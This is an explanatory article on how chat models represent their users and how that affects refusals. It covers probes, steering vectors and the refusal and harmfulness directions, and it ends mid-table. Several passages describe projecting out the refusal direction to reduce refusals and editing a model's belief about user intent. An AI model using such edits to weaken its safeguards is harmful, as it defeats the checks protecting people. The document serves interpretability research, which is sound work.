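# How language models represent their users, and how this affects refusals

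## What is a user representation, and how is refusal measured?

Chat models, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, adapt their answers to the user. A conversation contains clues to the user's age, occupation, country and purpose, and the numbers the model computes carry some trace of those clues. A *user representation* is whatever in those numbers encodes the model's inference about who the user is or what the user wants. Developers also train chat models to refuse requests that look harmful, and a model can refuse a question from one user but answer the same question from another. Since 2024, researchers have edited the user representation directly, kept the request the same, and counted how often the model refuses.

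Suppose two users ask a model, "How does someone open a pin tumbler lock without the key?" One has mentioned being apprenticed to a locksmith, and the other has mentioned two prison sentences for burglary. The model answers the apprentice and refuses the other user. Because the question is identical, the earlier sentence must have made the difference, but the two answers alone don't show how. The model may have formed a different picture of each person. It may have interpreted the question differently, as coursework in one case and as preparation for a crime in the other. It may have rated the question equally risky both times but applied a different threshold for refusing. Or the word "burglary" may have made a refusal more likely without the model forming any picture of the user.

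### True, stated and inferred identity

The second user might be a novelist trying out a character's voice. The true identity is then a novelist, the *stated identity* is a burglar, and the *inferred identity* is whatever the model takes the user to be, which could be a burglar, a novelist, or someone testing the model.

A stated identity can come from text the user didn't type. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues point out in *User awareness in frontier models* that the coding tool Claude Code puts the account holder's e-mail address in the model's context, and that memory files can add a name and profession. An inferred identity is one the model guesses from cues in the conversation. In *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) describe a conversation in Portuguese, which often forces a speaker to choose a gender for the person addressed. ChatGPT used masculine forms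 until the user mentioned thinking of wearing a dress, then switched to feminine ones.

Some research deals only with stated identity. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, gave its models descriptions of the users and told them not to speculate further, so it limits its conclusions to stated attributes. Such an instruction governs what a model writes, but the model may still infer attributes that weren't stated.

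The inferred identity is what matters for a user representation, but it is hard to check. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) observes that a model's belief about its user has no external ground truth. If a model takes a nurse for a doctor, an accurate measurement of its belief returns "doctor", even though the user is a nurse.

Many papers call a user representation a "user model". *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines it as the set of inferences a language model makes about the user during their interaction. The *user persona* is narrower, covering the traits the model attributes to the user, such as altruistic or law-abiding. *Who's asking?* (2024) defines the user persona as "the model's evaluation of the user's attributes". In that paper, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues steered such traits inside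 a chat model and counted its refusals.

The *assistant persona* is the character the model adopts when it answers. A language model is first trained to predict text and can continue the lines of any character. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes how later training teaches it to play one character, a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant. The two personas are easy to confuse because the same adjectives fit both. An obliging answer to the locksmith's apprentice might mean that the model represents this user as more trustworthy, or that it has adopted a more obliging character and would now answer anybody.

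### Activations, and how to read and edit them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a list of numbers, and it revises that list layer by layer. The list for one token at one layer is an *activation*. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, there are 32 layers and each activation has 4,096 numbers, by the description that Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, give of their set-up. Every layer adds to what is already there:

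new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, works on each token separately. The tokens of the lock question start out with the same word content for both users, so any difference in what they encode about the user must come through attention from the sentence about the apprenticeship or the prison terms.

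*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* notes that a model's inferences about the user do not appear at a fixed token position. Researchers have to choose which token and layer to examine, and finding no representation in one place does not rule out one elsewhere.

The simplest reading tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that learns to predict an attribute from activations. A linear probe gives each number in the activation h a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold:

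score = w·h + b, with a positive score meaning "attribute present"

The dot in w·h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Training chooses w and b so that the scores match labelled examples. A probe that predicts well shows that the information is available at that place, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the information or exactly what the probe has found. Viégas (2024) asked whether a social class probe that returned "wealthy" for the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" might have captured an attribute of the user or only an attribute of the user's words.

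To find out whether information matters, researchers change it. A *steering vector* is a vector that they add to or subtract from activations to shift a trait. They usually collect activations on two sets of prompts, A and B, that differ in the trait, and subtract one average from the other:

v = mean(A) − mean(B)

While the model processes a new request, researchers replace an activation h with h + αv, where v is the chosen direction and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the activation in the opposite direction. *Projecting out* instead removes the part of the activation that lies along v. If v has length 1, the edited activation is h − (h·v)v.

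This example uses two dimensions instead of 4,096, and its numbers are invented. Two prompts from users the model represents as law-abiding give the activations (3, 5) and (5, 5), with mean (4, 5). Two prompts from users it represents as lawbreakers give (1, 0) and (1, 2), with mean (1, 1). The steering vector is the first mean minus the second, (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the unit vector u = (0.6, 0.8). The projection onto u is 6.4 for the law-abiding mean and 1.4 for the lawbreaking mean. A probe that projects activations onto u and sets its threshold halfway between these values, at 3.9, classifies all four prompts correctly.

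A new request has h = (2, 1). Its score along u is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, which is on the lawbreaking side.

- Steering with α = 0.5 gives (2, 1) + (1.5, 2) = (3.5, 3). The score rises to 4.5, and the probe now returns "law-abiding". No word of the request has changed.
- Projecting out u from the original activation gives (2, 1) − 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), with a score of exactly 0.

Projecting out u after steering also gives (0.8, −0.6), because the operation removes any component along u. It can therefore test whether a steering effect depends on that direction. But the resulting score of 0 does not represent a neutral user. In this example, it is even further toward the lawbreaking side than the average lawbreaker's score. A large enough push in any direction may also disrupt the model, so careful steering experiments repeat the edit with a random vector of equal length.

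### The refusal direction and the harmfulness direction

The same subtraction can also be used to find a direction that controls refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) subtracted the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. They did this at different layers and tokens, and chose the candidate that best controlled refusal as the *refusal direction*. Researchers add this direction to a model's activations to increase refusal and project it out to reduce refusal.

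Despite its name, the refusal direction comes from contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones, not refused requests with answered ones. Chat models mostly refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so the two contrasts are nearly the same, and the direction could in principle represent either harmfulness or refusal.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguish harmfulness from refusal using harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. They take the *harmfulness direction*, which tracks the model's estimate of how harmful a request is, from the last token of the user's instruction. They take the refusal direction from the last token of the whole prompt, which comes later because chat software appends markers that close the user's turn. Researchers can then test whether a change of user shifts the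 model's activations along the harmfulness direction, the refusal direction or both.

### What counts as a refusal

The *refusal rate* is the share of test requests that the model declines. The *response rate* is the share that it answers or begins to answer. Both depend on how a person or program classifies each reply.

The simplest method is keyword matching. A program searches each answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts a refusal if it finds one. According to *CompOrca* (2026), most work uses the same thirteen phrases from a 2023 paper, often without changing them. A second method has another language model judge each answer, using either a classifier built for the purpose or a general model with written criteria. The results depend a good deal on how those criteria are worded. Ghandeharioun and colleagues ask their judge whether the response starts to answer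 or indicates willingness to answer, so a response that only opens by sounding willing counts as compliance. The third method is to have people read the answers, which is slow, and researchers mostly use it to check the other two.

Here is how some possible answers to the lock question would fare:

| Answer | Keyword match | Judge of willingness | Judge of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | refusal | declined | no help |
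| "I'm sorry you're locked out", then a full explanation | refusal | answered | help |
| "Sure, happy to explain!", then nothing of substance | no refusal | answered | no help |
| The history of locks, with no word on opening one | no refusal | unclear | no help |
| Repeated or garbled words | no refusal | unclear | no help |

The last three rows are neither refusals nor useful help. They matter here because steering can damage a model's text. Suppose a model declines 60 of 100 requests, answers 25 and produces gibberish for 15, and after steering it declines 20, answers 30 and produces gibberish for 50. The refusal rate alone, which fell by 40 points, would suggest that the model had become far more compliant, but the response rate rose by only 5 points while gibberish rose by 35.

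Several papers use finer categories to avoid this. Zhong and Li sort answers into refusal, bypass (no refusal phrase, and a safety classifier flags the content) and degenerate (neither refusal nor bypass, and typically incoherent or off topic). In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish full, partial and non-compliance. They classify an answer by the content it provides, even if it claims to refuse, because models sometimes declare a refusal and then comply. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) similarly has its judge count a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance, and an on-topic answer without the harmful specifics as refusal. Under other rules, that last answer could easily count as a partial success for the user, so refusal rates from two papers are seldom directly comparable.

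Comparing automated refusal labels with human ones gives a rough idea of how often the automated labels are wrong. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), phrase matching agreed with the human consensus on 90.0% of responses, and WildGuard, a purpose-built classifier, agreed on 96.3%. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), model judges and a human reader disagreed on 8 of 89 answers. In 7 of those, the judges labelled the answer a refusal and the human labelled it compliance. The sample deliberately favoured difficult answers, so the judges' usual error rate is probably lower.

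People do not always agree with each other either. The raters in Ghandeharioun and colleagues' study scored 0.415 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, even after the researchers dropped answers marked "not informative". Two coders in Li and colleagues' study agreed perfectly on 100 answers, but they had helped write the coding scheme. Repeated runs of the same judge can also disagree, especially about non-compliance. *CompOrca* ran its judge five times over some 4.2 million training examples, and the runs disagreed on only 4% of them. But they disagreed on about three quarters of the examples that at least one run marked as non-compliant. That corpus is ordinary training data, not a set of harmful requests, so the proportion may not carry over, but inconsistent judging probably makes small differences in refusal rate unreliable there too.

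### A hypothesis in four steps

With these tools the puzzle of the two users becomes something a researcher can test. The natural hypothesis is a causal chain:

words in the prompt → user representation → judgment of harm → refusal decision → text

1. The words about the user change the user representation. A probe can check this, provided it picks up more than the words themselves.
2. The user representation changes how harmful the model takes the request to be. The test is to edit the representation, hold the request fixed, and measure movement along the harmfulness direction.
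3. The judgment of harm changes the decision to refuse, which should appear as movement along the refusal direction.
4. The decision changes the text, which is what the refusal rate measures.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a shorter version of this logic, called causal mediation analysis, in *What Kind of User Are You?* They first measure how attributes in the input affect the internal representation, then how changes in the representation affect the output. An effect at both stages is much better evidence than a correlation between the prompt and the answer.

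Any of these steps could fail or be bypassed. The word "burglary" might raise refusal through word association, without involving the user representation. The user representation might act directly on the refusal decision, so that the model rates the lock question as equally harmful for both users but refuses only one of them. It might also change the assistant persona, which the chain doesn't include. The last step may include a further stage. In the account Zhong and Li use, the model first detects harm, then gathers the evidence along the refusal direction, and expresses a refusal only in its late layers, so a decision could form and never reach the text.

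A deeper difficulty with the second step is that a network may not store "this user means harm" and "this request is harmful" separately, even though they are different claims in English. If the two share a direction, editing the representation of the user also edits the judgment of harm, so they are not separate steps in the causal chain.

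## Can user attributes be read from a model's activations?

Researchers began by testing the first link of that chain, from the words in the prompt to a user representation. The idea came from the conversation in which ChatGPT switched between masculine and feminine forms in Portuguese. Weaver (2025), in *Inside the Black Box*, recounts that Viégas took the conversation to Wattenberg, and the two wondered whether the chatbot had an internal model of gender. Outsiders can't inspect ChatGPT's activations, so their group at Harvard looked for such a model in Llama-2-Chat-13B, Meta's open chat model with 13 billion parameters.

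### Probes for age, gender, education and class

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained linear probes for users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The model they studied is now old, but later experiments use their method.

A probe needs labelled examples, and few real conversations are labelled with the user's age or income. The researchers therefore instructed two language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat itself, to play users with a given attribute and to reveal it. They generated a few thousand conversations per attribute. Age had four classes (child, adolescent, adult and older adult), socioeconomic status had three (lower, middle and upper), education had three, and gender had two. The researchers also generated non-binary users but dropped them. According to Yida Chen's project page, *Demo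 of our TalkTuner system*, the data and the resulting classifiers confused non-binary identity with sexual orientation.

The researchers trained two probes for each attribute, using a different activation for each. For the *reading probe*, they appended an unfinished sentence to the conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and took the activation at the end of that sentence. The model is about to name an age at that point, so any information it has about the user's age should be available. For the *control probe*, they appended nothing and took the activation at the end of the user's message, where the model would normally begin its answer. On conversations held back from training, the reading probes were right 94% to 98% of the time and the control probes 91% to 96%. Guessing would be right 25% of the time for age and 50% for gender.

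The group then steered the model with the control probes, leaving the chat history unchanged. They multiplied the probe's own weights for the class they wanted by a strength N and added the result to the activations, rather than using a difference between two averages. In one example, a user in Boston asks how best to travel to Hawaii. With the user's status at "middle", the model answers that plenty of airlines offer direct or connecting flights. With the status steered to "low", it instead answers that there are no direct flights from Boston and suggests connections through cities like Los Angeles. As the researchers steered more strongly towards "upper class", the model recommended more expensive New York apartments and cars. The control probes steered better than the reading probes despite being less accurate, an early sign that the best direction for predicting an attribute need not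 be the best one for changing behaviour.

The dashboard, TalkTuner, displays the probes' confidence in each attribute after every turn and lets the user override it. Viégas and Wattenberg had proposed such a display in a 2023 essay. In a study with 19 participants, the probes' average accuracy on age, gender and education rose over the conversation, reaching 78% after six turns. That is encouraging for probes trained entirely on role-play, but it rests on at most 57 judgments. If the participants were students, as Weaver describes them, a probe that always returned "adult" would also have been right about almost everyone's age. Some participants used the controls to look for bias and found that the chatbot gave women shorter and less detailed answers than men.

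### What stereotyped cues do to the inferred user

A language model playing a wealthy or elderly user will rely on stereotypes. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, point out that the role-played conversations convey the user's attributes mostly this way, which makes it impossible to isolate how stereotypes affect the inferred identity. Their own experiment varies the stereotypes and the stated identity separately.

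The researchers built 14,000 conversations from templates. In each one, the user first gives an introduction that either states an attribute, such as being 16 years old, or states none. The user then makes six rounds of small requests for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The items are either neutral, such as bread or watching movies, or stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup for Asian users or beer for men. In some conversations, the stereotypes conflict with the introduction. The researchers ran the conversations on three small open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

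The probes were trained only on the introductions, with an extra class for introductions that gave no information. Sentences like "Hello I am a 16-year-old" can't teach a probe to associate miso soup with any group, so if a probe returns "Asian" after a conversation about miso soup, the association must come from the language model.

When a conversation included stereotypically Asian items, the probe often classified the user as Asian. On Gemma, it did so in 98.8% of these conversations, against 7.4% of those with neutral items. On Llama, it did so in 24.6% of conversations with the stereotypes and in none without them. The models rarely stated this inference. When the simulated user asked "What is my race?" or a similar question, at most 2% of answers named the stereotyped group. Indirect requests revealed more. After one stereotypically Asian conversation, the simulated user asked Llama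 for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", and Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

Stating an identity weakened the effect but did not remove it. Llama's probe returned the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations where the user's hobbies and tastes clashed with their stated gender. Gemma was more susceptible. For some groups, including white and non-binary users, its probe chose the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of conversations and the stated group in 24% to 39%.

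But in neutral conversations where the user had stated no age, the probes on Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child". It is hard to see why the models would infer this about someone who likes bread and watching movies. The probes were trained on single introductions, and the drift may only reflect a difference between those activations and the ones from six rounds later.

Neplenbroek and colleagues then used the probe weights to change the representation, as Chen's group had. In the conversations with a clash, they steered the models back towards the stated identity. At the end of the conversation, the stated group was then the most probable completion of "I think the gender of this user is" (or the equivalent for another attribute) in more than 77% of cases, and in all cases for many groups. The models also mentioned that group more often in their answers. Too much steering reduced an answer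 to just the name of the group.

Where the user had stated nothing, the researchers steered towards "no information" to try to make the model represent the user as neutral. This mostly failed, and answers to the indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often than before. This is probably because the probe learned "no information" from introductions that lacked a statement. The direction that separates those introductions from "I am a woman" may not lead to a state in which the model represents no gender for the user, and the model may not use that direction at all.

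### A classifier that only counts words

These results don't show how much the original probes found beyond the text itself. Garg (2026) tested this in *How High Is 0.6?* by training a classifier with no language model on the conversations Chen's group released. Its only input is how often each word, pair of adjacent words and short string of letters occurs in a conversation, with less weight for those that occur in many conversations. Garg calls the accuracy of such a classifier the *floor*, because a probe that scores no higher is not evidence that the model adds anything.

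| Attribute | Reading probe | Control probe | Word counts, whole conversation | Word counts, user's turns only | Word counts, trained on GPT-3.5's text and tested on Llama-2-Chat's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.98 | no data |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

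The accuracies of all four reading probes lie within the floor's 95% confidence interval, and those of all four control probes fall below the floor's estimated value. The classifier does about as well from the user's turns alone, so the cues are in what the role-played user writes, not in how the chatbot answers. The last column shows that the cues carry over only partly from one role-playing model to the other. Accuracy drops, so some of what the classifier learned was GPT-3.5's writing style, which had nothing to do with the attribute.

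Garg also proposes a general measure for probes, the share of the available room above the floor that a probe recovers:

U = (probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the best possible accuracy from the full input, which Garg sets to 1 for these probes. U is about 0.27 for gender, 0.11 for age and −0.24 for education. The floors are so close to the ceiling that a difference of one or two points in accuracy changes U greatly, which is why Garg prefers to compare the raw accuracies here.

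Other probes have passed the same check. Garg applies it to published probes that predict whether a statement is true. These probes were trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on statements about Spanish–English translations, where they scored 0.97. A word-count classifier trained and tested the same way scored 0.49, no better than chance. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) likewise found that a classifier built on word statistics did significantly worse than an activation probe on its evaluation datasets.

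Garg's conclusion is narrower than the table may suggest. The role-players were told to reveal the attribute, so the label is visible in the text by design. The accuracies therefore cannot establish whether Llama-2-Chat has a user model. The text is a model's only source of information about the user, so its activations can't contain more of that information than the text does. If every role-played pensioner mentions grandchildren, a word counter and a model with a detailed representation of its user will both score 98%.

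Chen and colleagues anticipated part of this worry. Their probes became more accurate in deeper layers, and they argued that a probe that only recovered the raw text should do just as well in the early ones. This argument is weaker than it seems, because the probe reads the activation of a single token, and in the first layers attention has not yet brought much information there from the rest of the conversation. Accuracy would rise with depth even if the model only collected words that hint at the user's attributes at that token.

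Their appendix has a better answer. The group applied the gender probes, trained on role-play, to text from Reddit, where the reading probe reached an accuracy of 0.85 and the control probe 0.70. Word habits peculiar to GPT-3.5 should be of little help on Reddit, just as wording about numbers was of little help with translations. But Garg's analysis includes no baseline for the Reddit text, so it is unclear how much of the 0.85 is easy to reach. In the original data, the Llama-2-Chat conversations may be the place to look. Word counts predicted gender there with only 0.77 accuracy, which leaves room for a probe to do better. We can't tell whether it does, because the published probe accuracies pool the Llama-2-Chat and GPT-3.5 conversations.

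### "A world model or a word model?"

The Harvard group had asked the question in almost the same terms two years earlier. In the talk *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2024) outlined two routes from the user's input to the chatbot's output. One runs through a user model, and the other consists of "simple word associations". They offered a test for each half of the first route: from input to user model, and from user model to output.

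The first test measured what the socioeconomic probe predicted about the user when the model was given sentences of the form "I have a [brand] car" and "George told me his friend has a [brand] car", with brands ranging from Kia to Rolls-Royce. The car George's friend owns is little or no evidence of the user's wealth.

A word counter fails this test because it adds up a fixed score for each word or phrase, so the brand makes the same difference in both sentences, whatever the scores are. With invented scores of +3 for "Rolls-Royce", −1 for "Kia" and +0.5 for "I have", the user with the Rolls-Royce scores 3.5 and the user with the Kia −0.5, a gap of 4. With George's friend, "I have" drops out and the scores are 3 and −1, but the gap is still 4. A probe that tracks the user should show a large gap between brands when the sentence is about the user's car and hardly any when it is about George's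 friend.

Viégas and Wattenberg took the result as evidence for a user model. They presented it only as a plot, without numbers, so it is hard to judge how clean the separation was, and it covers one attribute in short template sentences. It is doubtful that models keep track of which person an attribute belongs to in longer, messier conversations. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), a personalisation benchmark, tests how well models infer users' preferences from long chat histories. Models got the user's own preferences right 42.1% of the time, but only 17.5% when they had to tell another person's preferences from the user's. They also did better with preferences that fit a stereotype (48.9%) than with those that ran against one (33.0%). These scores measure answers rather than activations, but a model that reliably stored whether a preference belonged to the user or to someone else ought to do better.

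The second test, the steering experiment with the flights to Hawaii, shows that the direction found by the probe can change the model's output. This is stronger evidence than any accuracy figure, because the word counter can't be used to steer the model. But the changed answers don't establish what the direction encodes, since the model will recommend expensive apartments whether it encodes "this user is rich" or "this conversation is about expensive things".

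A more recent experiment with better controls has the same ambiguity. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) wrote pairs of conversations on the same topic. Only one conversation in each pair contained cues to the user's race, gender or age, such as a Kwanzaa celebration, and both ended with the same request for five films. The researchers subtracted the neutral conversation's activation from the cued conversation's, and compared the size of the difference with how much the recommendations changed. Across 50 pairs, the correlation reached 0.87 in the best case. It was much weaker for cues that didn't change the recommendations, such as those for white users. Projecting out the average difference suppressed the cues' effect on the recommendations, often more thoroughly than telling the model to ignore demographics.

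The difference in activations therefore affects the answer, at least in the three models where Yan and colleagues tried removing it. But they acknowledge that their design can't distinguish an abstract representation of the user's demographic group from the model simply continuing the subject. After text about Kwanzaa, a model may suggest films with Black leads because it represents the user as Black, or because films about Black families are a natural next topic.

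The miso soup results are only partial evidence that the model represents the user's race. The probe could not have learned the association from its training sentences, so it was not just counting words. But the language model may have associated the soup with Asia rather than with the user, and the unfinished sentence about "the race of this user" may then have triggered that association.

In *Dashboards for AI* (2025), the original proponents, Viégas and Wattenberg, call the idea that networks contain interpretable world models controversial. They find it "certainly plausible" that a language model is instead a haphazard collection of statistics, but they suspect that a typical network combines interpretable models with inscrutable memorised statistics. This seems the most reasonable guess at present for the user representation too.

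### Data that would settle it

Garg asks for data in which the wording doesn't cue the attribute. Taken literally this would be self-defeating, because a model can't infer what nothing in the text suggests. The requirement has to be that no word or phrase gives the attribute away by itself, while the text as a whole still does. Take these two messages:

- "I am much older than my brother, who retires this spring."
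- "My brother, who retires this spring, is much older than I am."

The two messages share nearly all their words, but the first user is probably past seventy and the second may be forty. With enough such pairs, and with the phrasing balanced so that word order doesn't become a cue, a classifier that only counts words would score near chance. A probe that still got the ages right would have detected something the model had inferred about the user. The car sentences are a small version of this design. Nobody seems to have built a large one and reported the word-counting classifier's score alongside the probe's.

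The other option is to use real conversations with users who reported their own attributes. According to Weaver, participants at a Harvard workshop on the dashboard also asked for this. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*. They trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using two collections totaling about 34,500 English conversations, with no participant in both the training and the test data. They scored the probes by macro F1, which averages over the classes so that a probe can't score well by always guessing the largest one.

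The probes generally beat random and majority guessing in some later layers, but not by much. The best scores were around 40 out of 100 with all classes and around 70 with two balanced classes. English proficiency was the easiest attribute to predict, and it also shows most directly in a person's wording. When asked outright, Kimi K2.6, a far larger model, beat the majority guess for only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency. Similarly, Holmov and colleagues' probes, trained on explicit cues, fell from 0.99 to 0.43 on natural conversations with Llama-3.1.

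The topic of a conversation affected the model's answers more than the user's demographics did. The researchers appended the same questions to each conversation, such as what salary to ask for in a new job. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between demographic groups, the groups furthest apart differed by about $360 on average. Individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000, and the topic was generally the best predictor of the difference. Talk of luxury travel raised the recommended salary, while talk of a job search lowered it. Younger users got slightly lower recommendations, but they also talked more about looking for work. Such a difference can seem to come from the model's representation of the user when the model has only reacted to the topic.

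Even this study doesn't show whether the models represent their users or only the words in the conversation. It compares the probes with guessing, not with a classifier based on word counts. It also doesn't measure how much could be inferred from the conversations, so a low score might mean that the models infer little about their users, or that a single conversation about recipes contains little to infer. A probe can also score poorly because it is trained on users' true identities, while the model has a definite but wrong idea of who they are.

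## Can a model's own belief about its user be read and edited?

*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. A model that infers that the user is French gives the rate for the euro, even if the user is a tourist from Chile. To explain that answer, researchers need to know what the model inferred about the user.

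A model's written reasoning may not reveal what it believes about its user. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude models the names, e-mail addresses and professions of 280 people. When the user was a prominent figure in AI, Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly less confident that it would act as it had predicted. But across the main experiments, the available reasoning mentioned who the user was in under 1% of trials.

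### Revealed belief

Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, infer the model's belief from its behaviour. They continue a conversation with questions whose answers depend on an attribute of the user, such as nationality, but which don't mention it. One such question is where to renew a driver's licence. If the model suggests a renewal centre in Tokyo, it is treating the user as someone who lives in Japan. A second language model reads each answer and gives a probability for each value of the attribute. These probabilities, averaged over the answers, are the first model's *revealed belief*.

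"Belief" here does not imply consciousness. Holmov and colleagues also use the word, and appeal to Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which beliefs are understood through their role in explaining and predicting behaviour.

Choi and colleagues set two tests for anything that claims to be the user representation:

- **Consistency:** the value that researchers read from the activations should match the revealed belief.
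- **Control:** if they edit the activations so that the reading changes from female to male, the model's behaviour should change too. It might now recommend a suit for a wedding instead of a dress.

More than one representation might pass both tests. The researchers doubt that a model's "true" representation of an attribute is always well defined, and they aim only to predict what the model does, including after edits.

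### Reading the belief in real conversations

To train a reader, the group needed many examples in which the model's belief was known. They wrote system prompts (the instructions that come before a conversation) revealing one of 80 attributes, such as that the user exercises a few times a month. They paired each prompt with a question for which the attribute matters, such as how many calories to eat per day. They kept a pair only if the model's answers reflected the attribute, and did so more than its answers without the system prompt. They made this comparison because a model may assume by default that a user is American, for example, whatever the prompt contains. For Llama-3.1-8B, they kept about 79,000 of 399,000 pairs. Some of the discarded pairs were poor examples, but even stating an attribute clearly doesn't guarantee that the model will use it.

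The reader adapts a method that Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in *LatentQA*. It is a copy of the model under study, called a decoder. The decoder receives activations in place of ordinary words, followed by a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" Choi and colleagues fine-tuned it to answer correctly. They supplied activations only from the user's question, so the decoder couldn't just read the attribute where the system prompt stated it. Unlike a probe, the decoder can answer questions about attributes that were not in its training data.

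The hardest test used PRISM, a collection of real conversations with people who had filled in a demographic survey. For Llama-3.1-8B, the decoder matched the users' actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on the users' actual gender did. We would expect these results if the decoder is picking up the model's guess about the user and that guess is often wrong.

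The result is narrow, though, because gender was the only attribute for which the group could measure revealed belief in these conversations. They found only two suitable requests, one for a Wikipedia-style infobox about the user and one for an obituary, and they discarded conversations in which the two gave different genders. With the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the decoder had a bigger advantage over asking directly. It got the users' gender right 47% of the time, compared with 26% for an open question and 6% for multiple choice. Asking probably did worse because the model often wouldn't guess. But a coin toss would do about as well as the decoder if the sample had equal numbers of men and women.

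It is also hard to tell why a decoder gives a particular answer. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) addressed this by compressing each token's activation into 16 active concepts, chosen from a dictionary of 32,768, before passing it to the decoder. With enough pretraining, this decoder answered questions about users' gender and age roughly as well as one without the restriction, although neither attribute was in its question-answering data. Researchers can inspect the concepts. In one example, the system prompt mentioned "male-pattern genetic predispositions" and the user asked about hormonal imbalances. The relevant concepts included the names Jeff and Luis, which were not in the prompt.

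### Why a readable belief may not be an editable one

For the control test, Choi and colleagues adjusted the activations in 20 small steps so that the decoder would output a different attribute. They then put the adjusted activations back into the original model and checked its behaviour. They compared a decoder that received activations from every layer with one that received activations only from a middle layer.

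The all-layer and middle-layer decoders read the model's beliefs about equally well. Edits made with the all-layer decoder changed the model's behaviour for most of the attribute pairs tested. Edits made with the middle-layer decoder misled that decoder into changing its answers but had much less effect on the model's behaviour.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) reports a similar gap in a model fine-tuned to make recommendations. A belief could still be read in the upper layers, but editing it there didn't steer the recommendations. Editing a single layer at a single token also had no effect, so the information seems to be spread out.

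A third experiment by Choi and colleagues gives better evidence that the decoder tracks something the model uses. They traced which neurons affected the model's answer about a user's country, and found 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. In one test, the user can't start the day without kimchi jjigae, a Korean stew. As the researchers turned up the France neurons, Llama became more likely to give France as this user's country, and the decoder's answer changed in the same way. The middle-layer decoder did as well here as the all-layer one, though neither had been trained on edits like this.

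### Training one representation for reading and writing

Holmov and colleagues trained reading and editing together. Their method, Belief Self-Distillation, uses two copies of a model and leaves the weights of both unchanged.

1. **Measure the belief.** The researchers show the model a conversation and ask a multiple-choice question about the user, such as whether the user's intent is benign or adversarial. They record the probability of each option, repeat this with different wordings and option orders, and average. The result is a distribution b, for example 0.8 benign and 0.2 adversarial.
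2. **Read.** The first copy processes the conversation without the question. A matrix A, the *read map*, compresses the activation at the last token from 4,096 numbers to 128: v = A·h.
3. **Write.** The second copy receives the question but never the conversation. A matrix B, the *write map*, converts v back into 4,096 numbers, and the researchers add these to the second copy's activation: new h = old h + B·v.
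4. **Compare.** The second copy's answers give another distribution, b̂. Training adjusts A and B to make b̂ as close as possible to b.

The measure of closeness in the last step is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(b, b̂) = sum over the options of b × ln(b / b̂)

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If b is (0.8, 0.2) and the second copy answers (0.5, 0.5), it is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or about 0.19. The second copy can reduce the divergence only by using the 128 numbers, because it has no other information about the conversation.

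The researchers used 13 attributes. Five are demographic, such as gender and income, and the other eight include intent, emotional state and trust in AI. They trained maps for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B on about 50,000 conversations, drawn from ordinary chats and a slightly larger set of adversarial prompts.

The compression loses little information about the model's beliefs. On Llama, probes predicting those beliefs had a macro F1 of 0.67 from the 128 numbers, 0.70 from the full activation, and 0.32 from random vectors.

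To edit a belief, the researchers subtracted the average v for one value, such as "male", from the average for another, such as "female", and added the result to the model's activations through B. They did this for 86 pairs of values and measured the *flip rate*, the share of multiple-choice answers that changed:

| Model | Steering through the 128 numbers | Steering the raw activation | Random vector |
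|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
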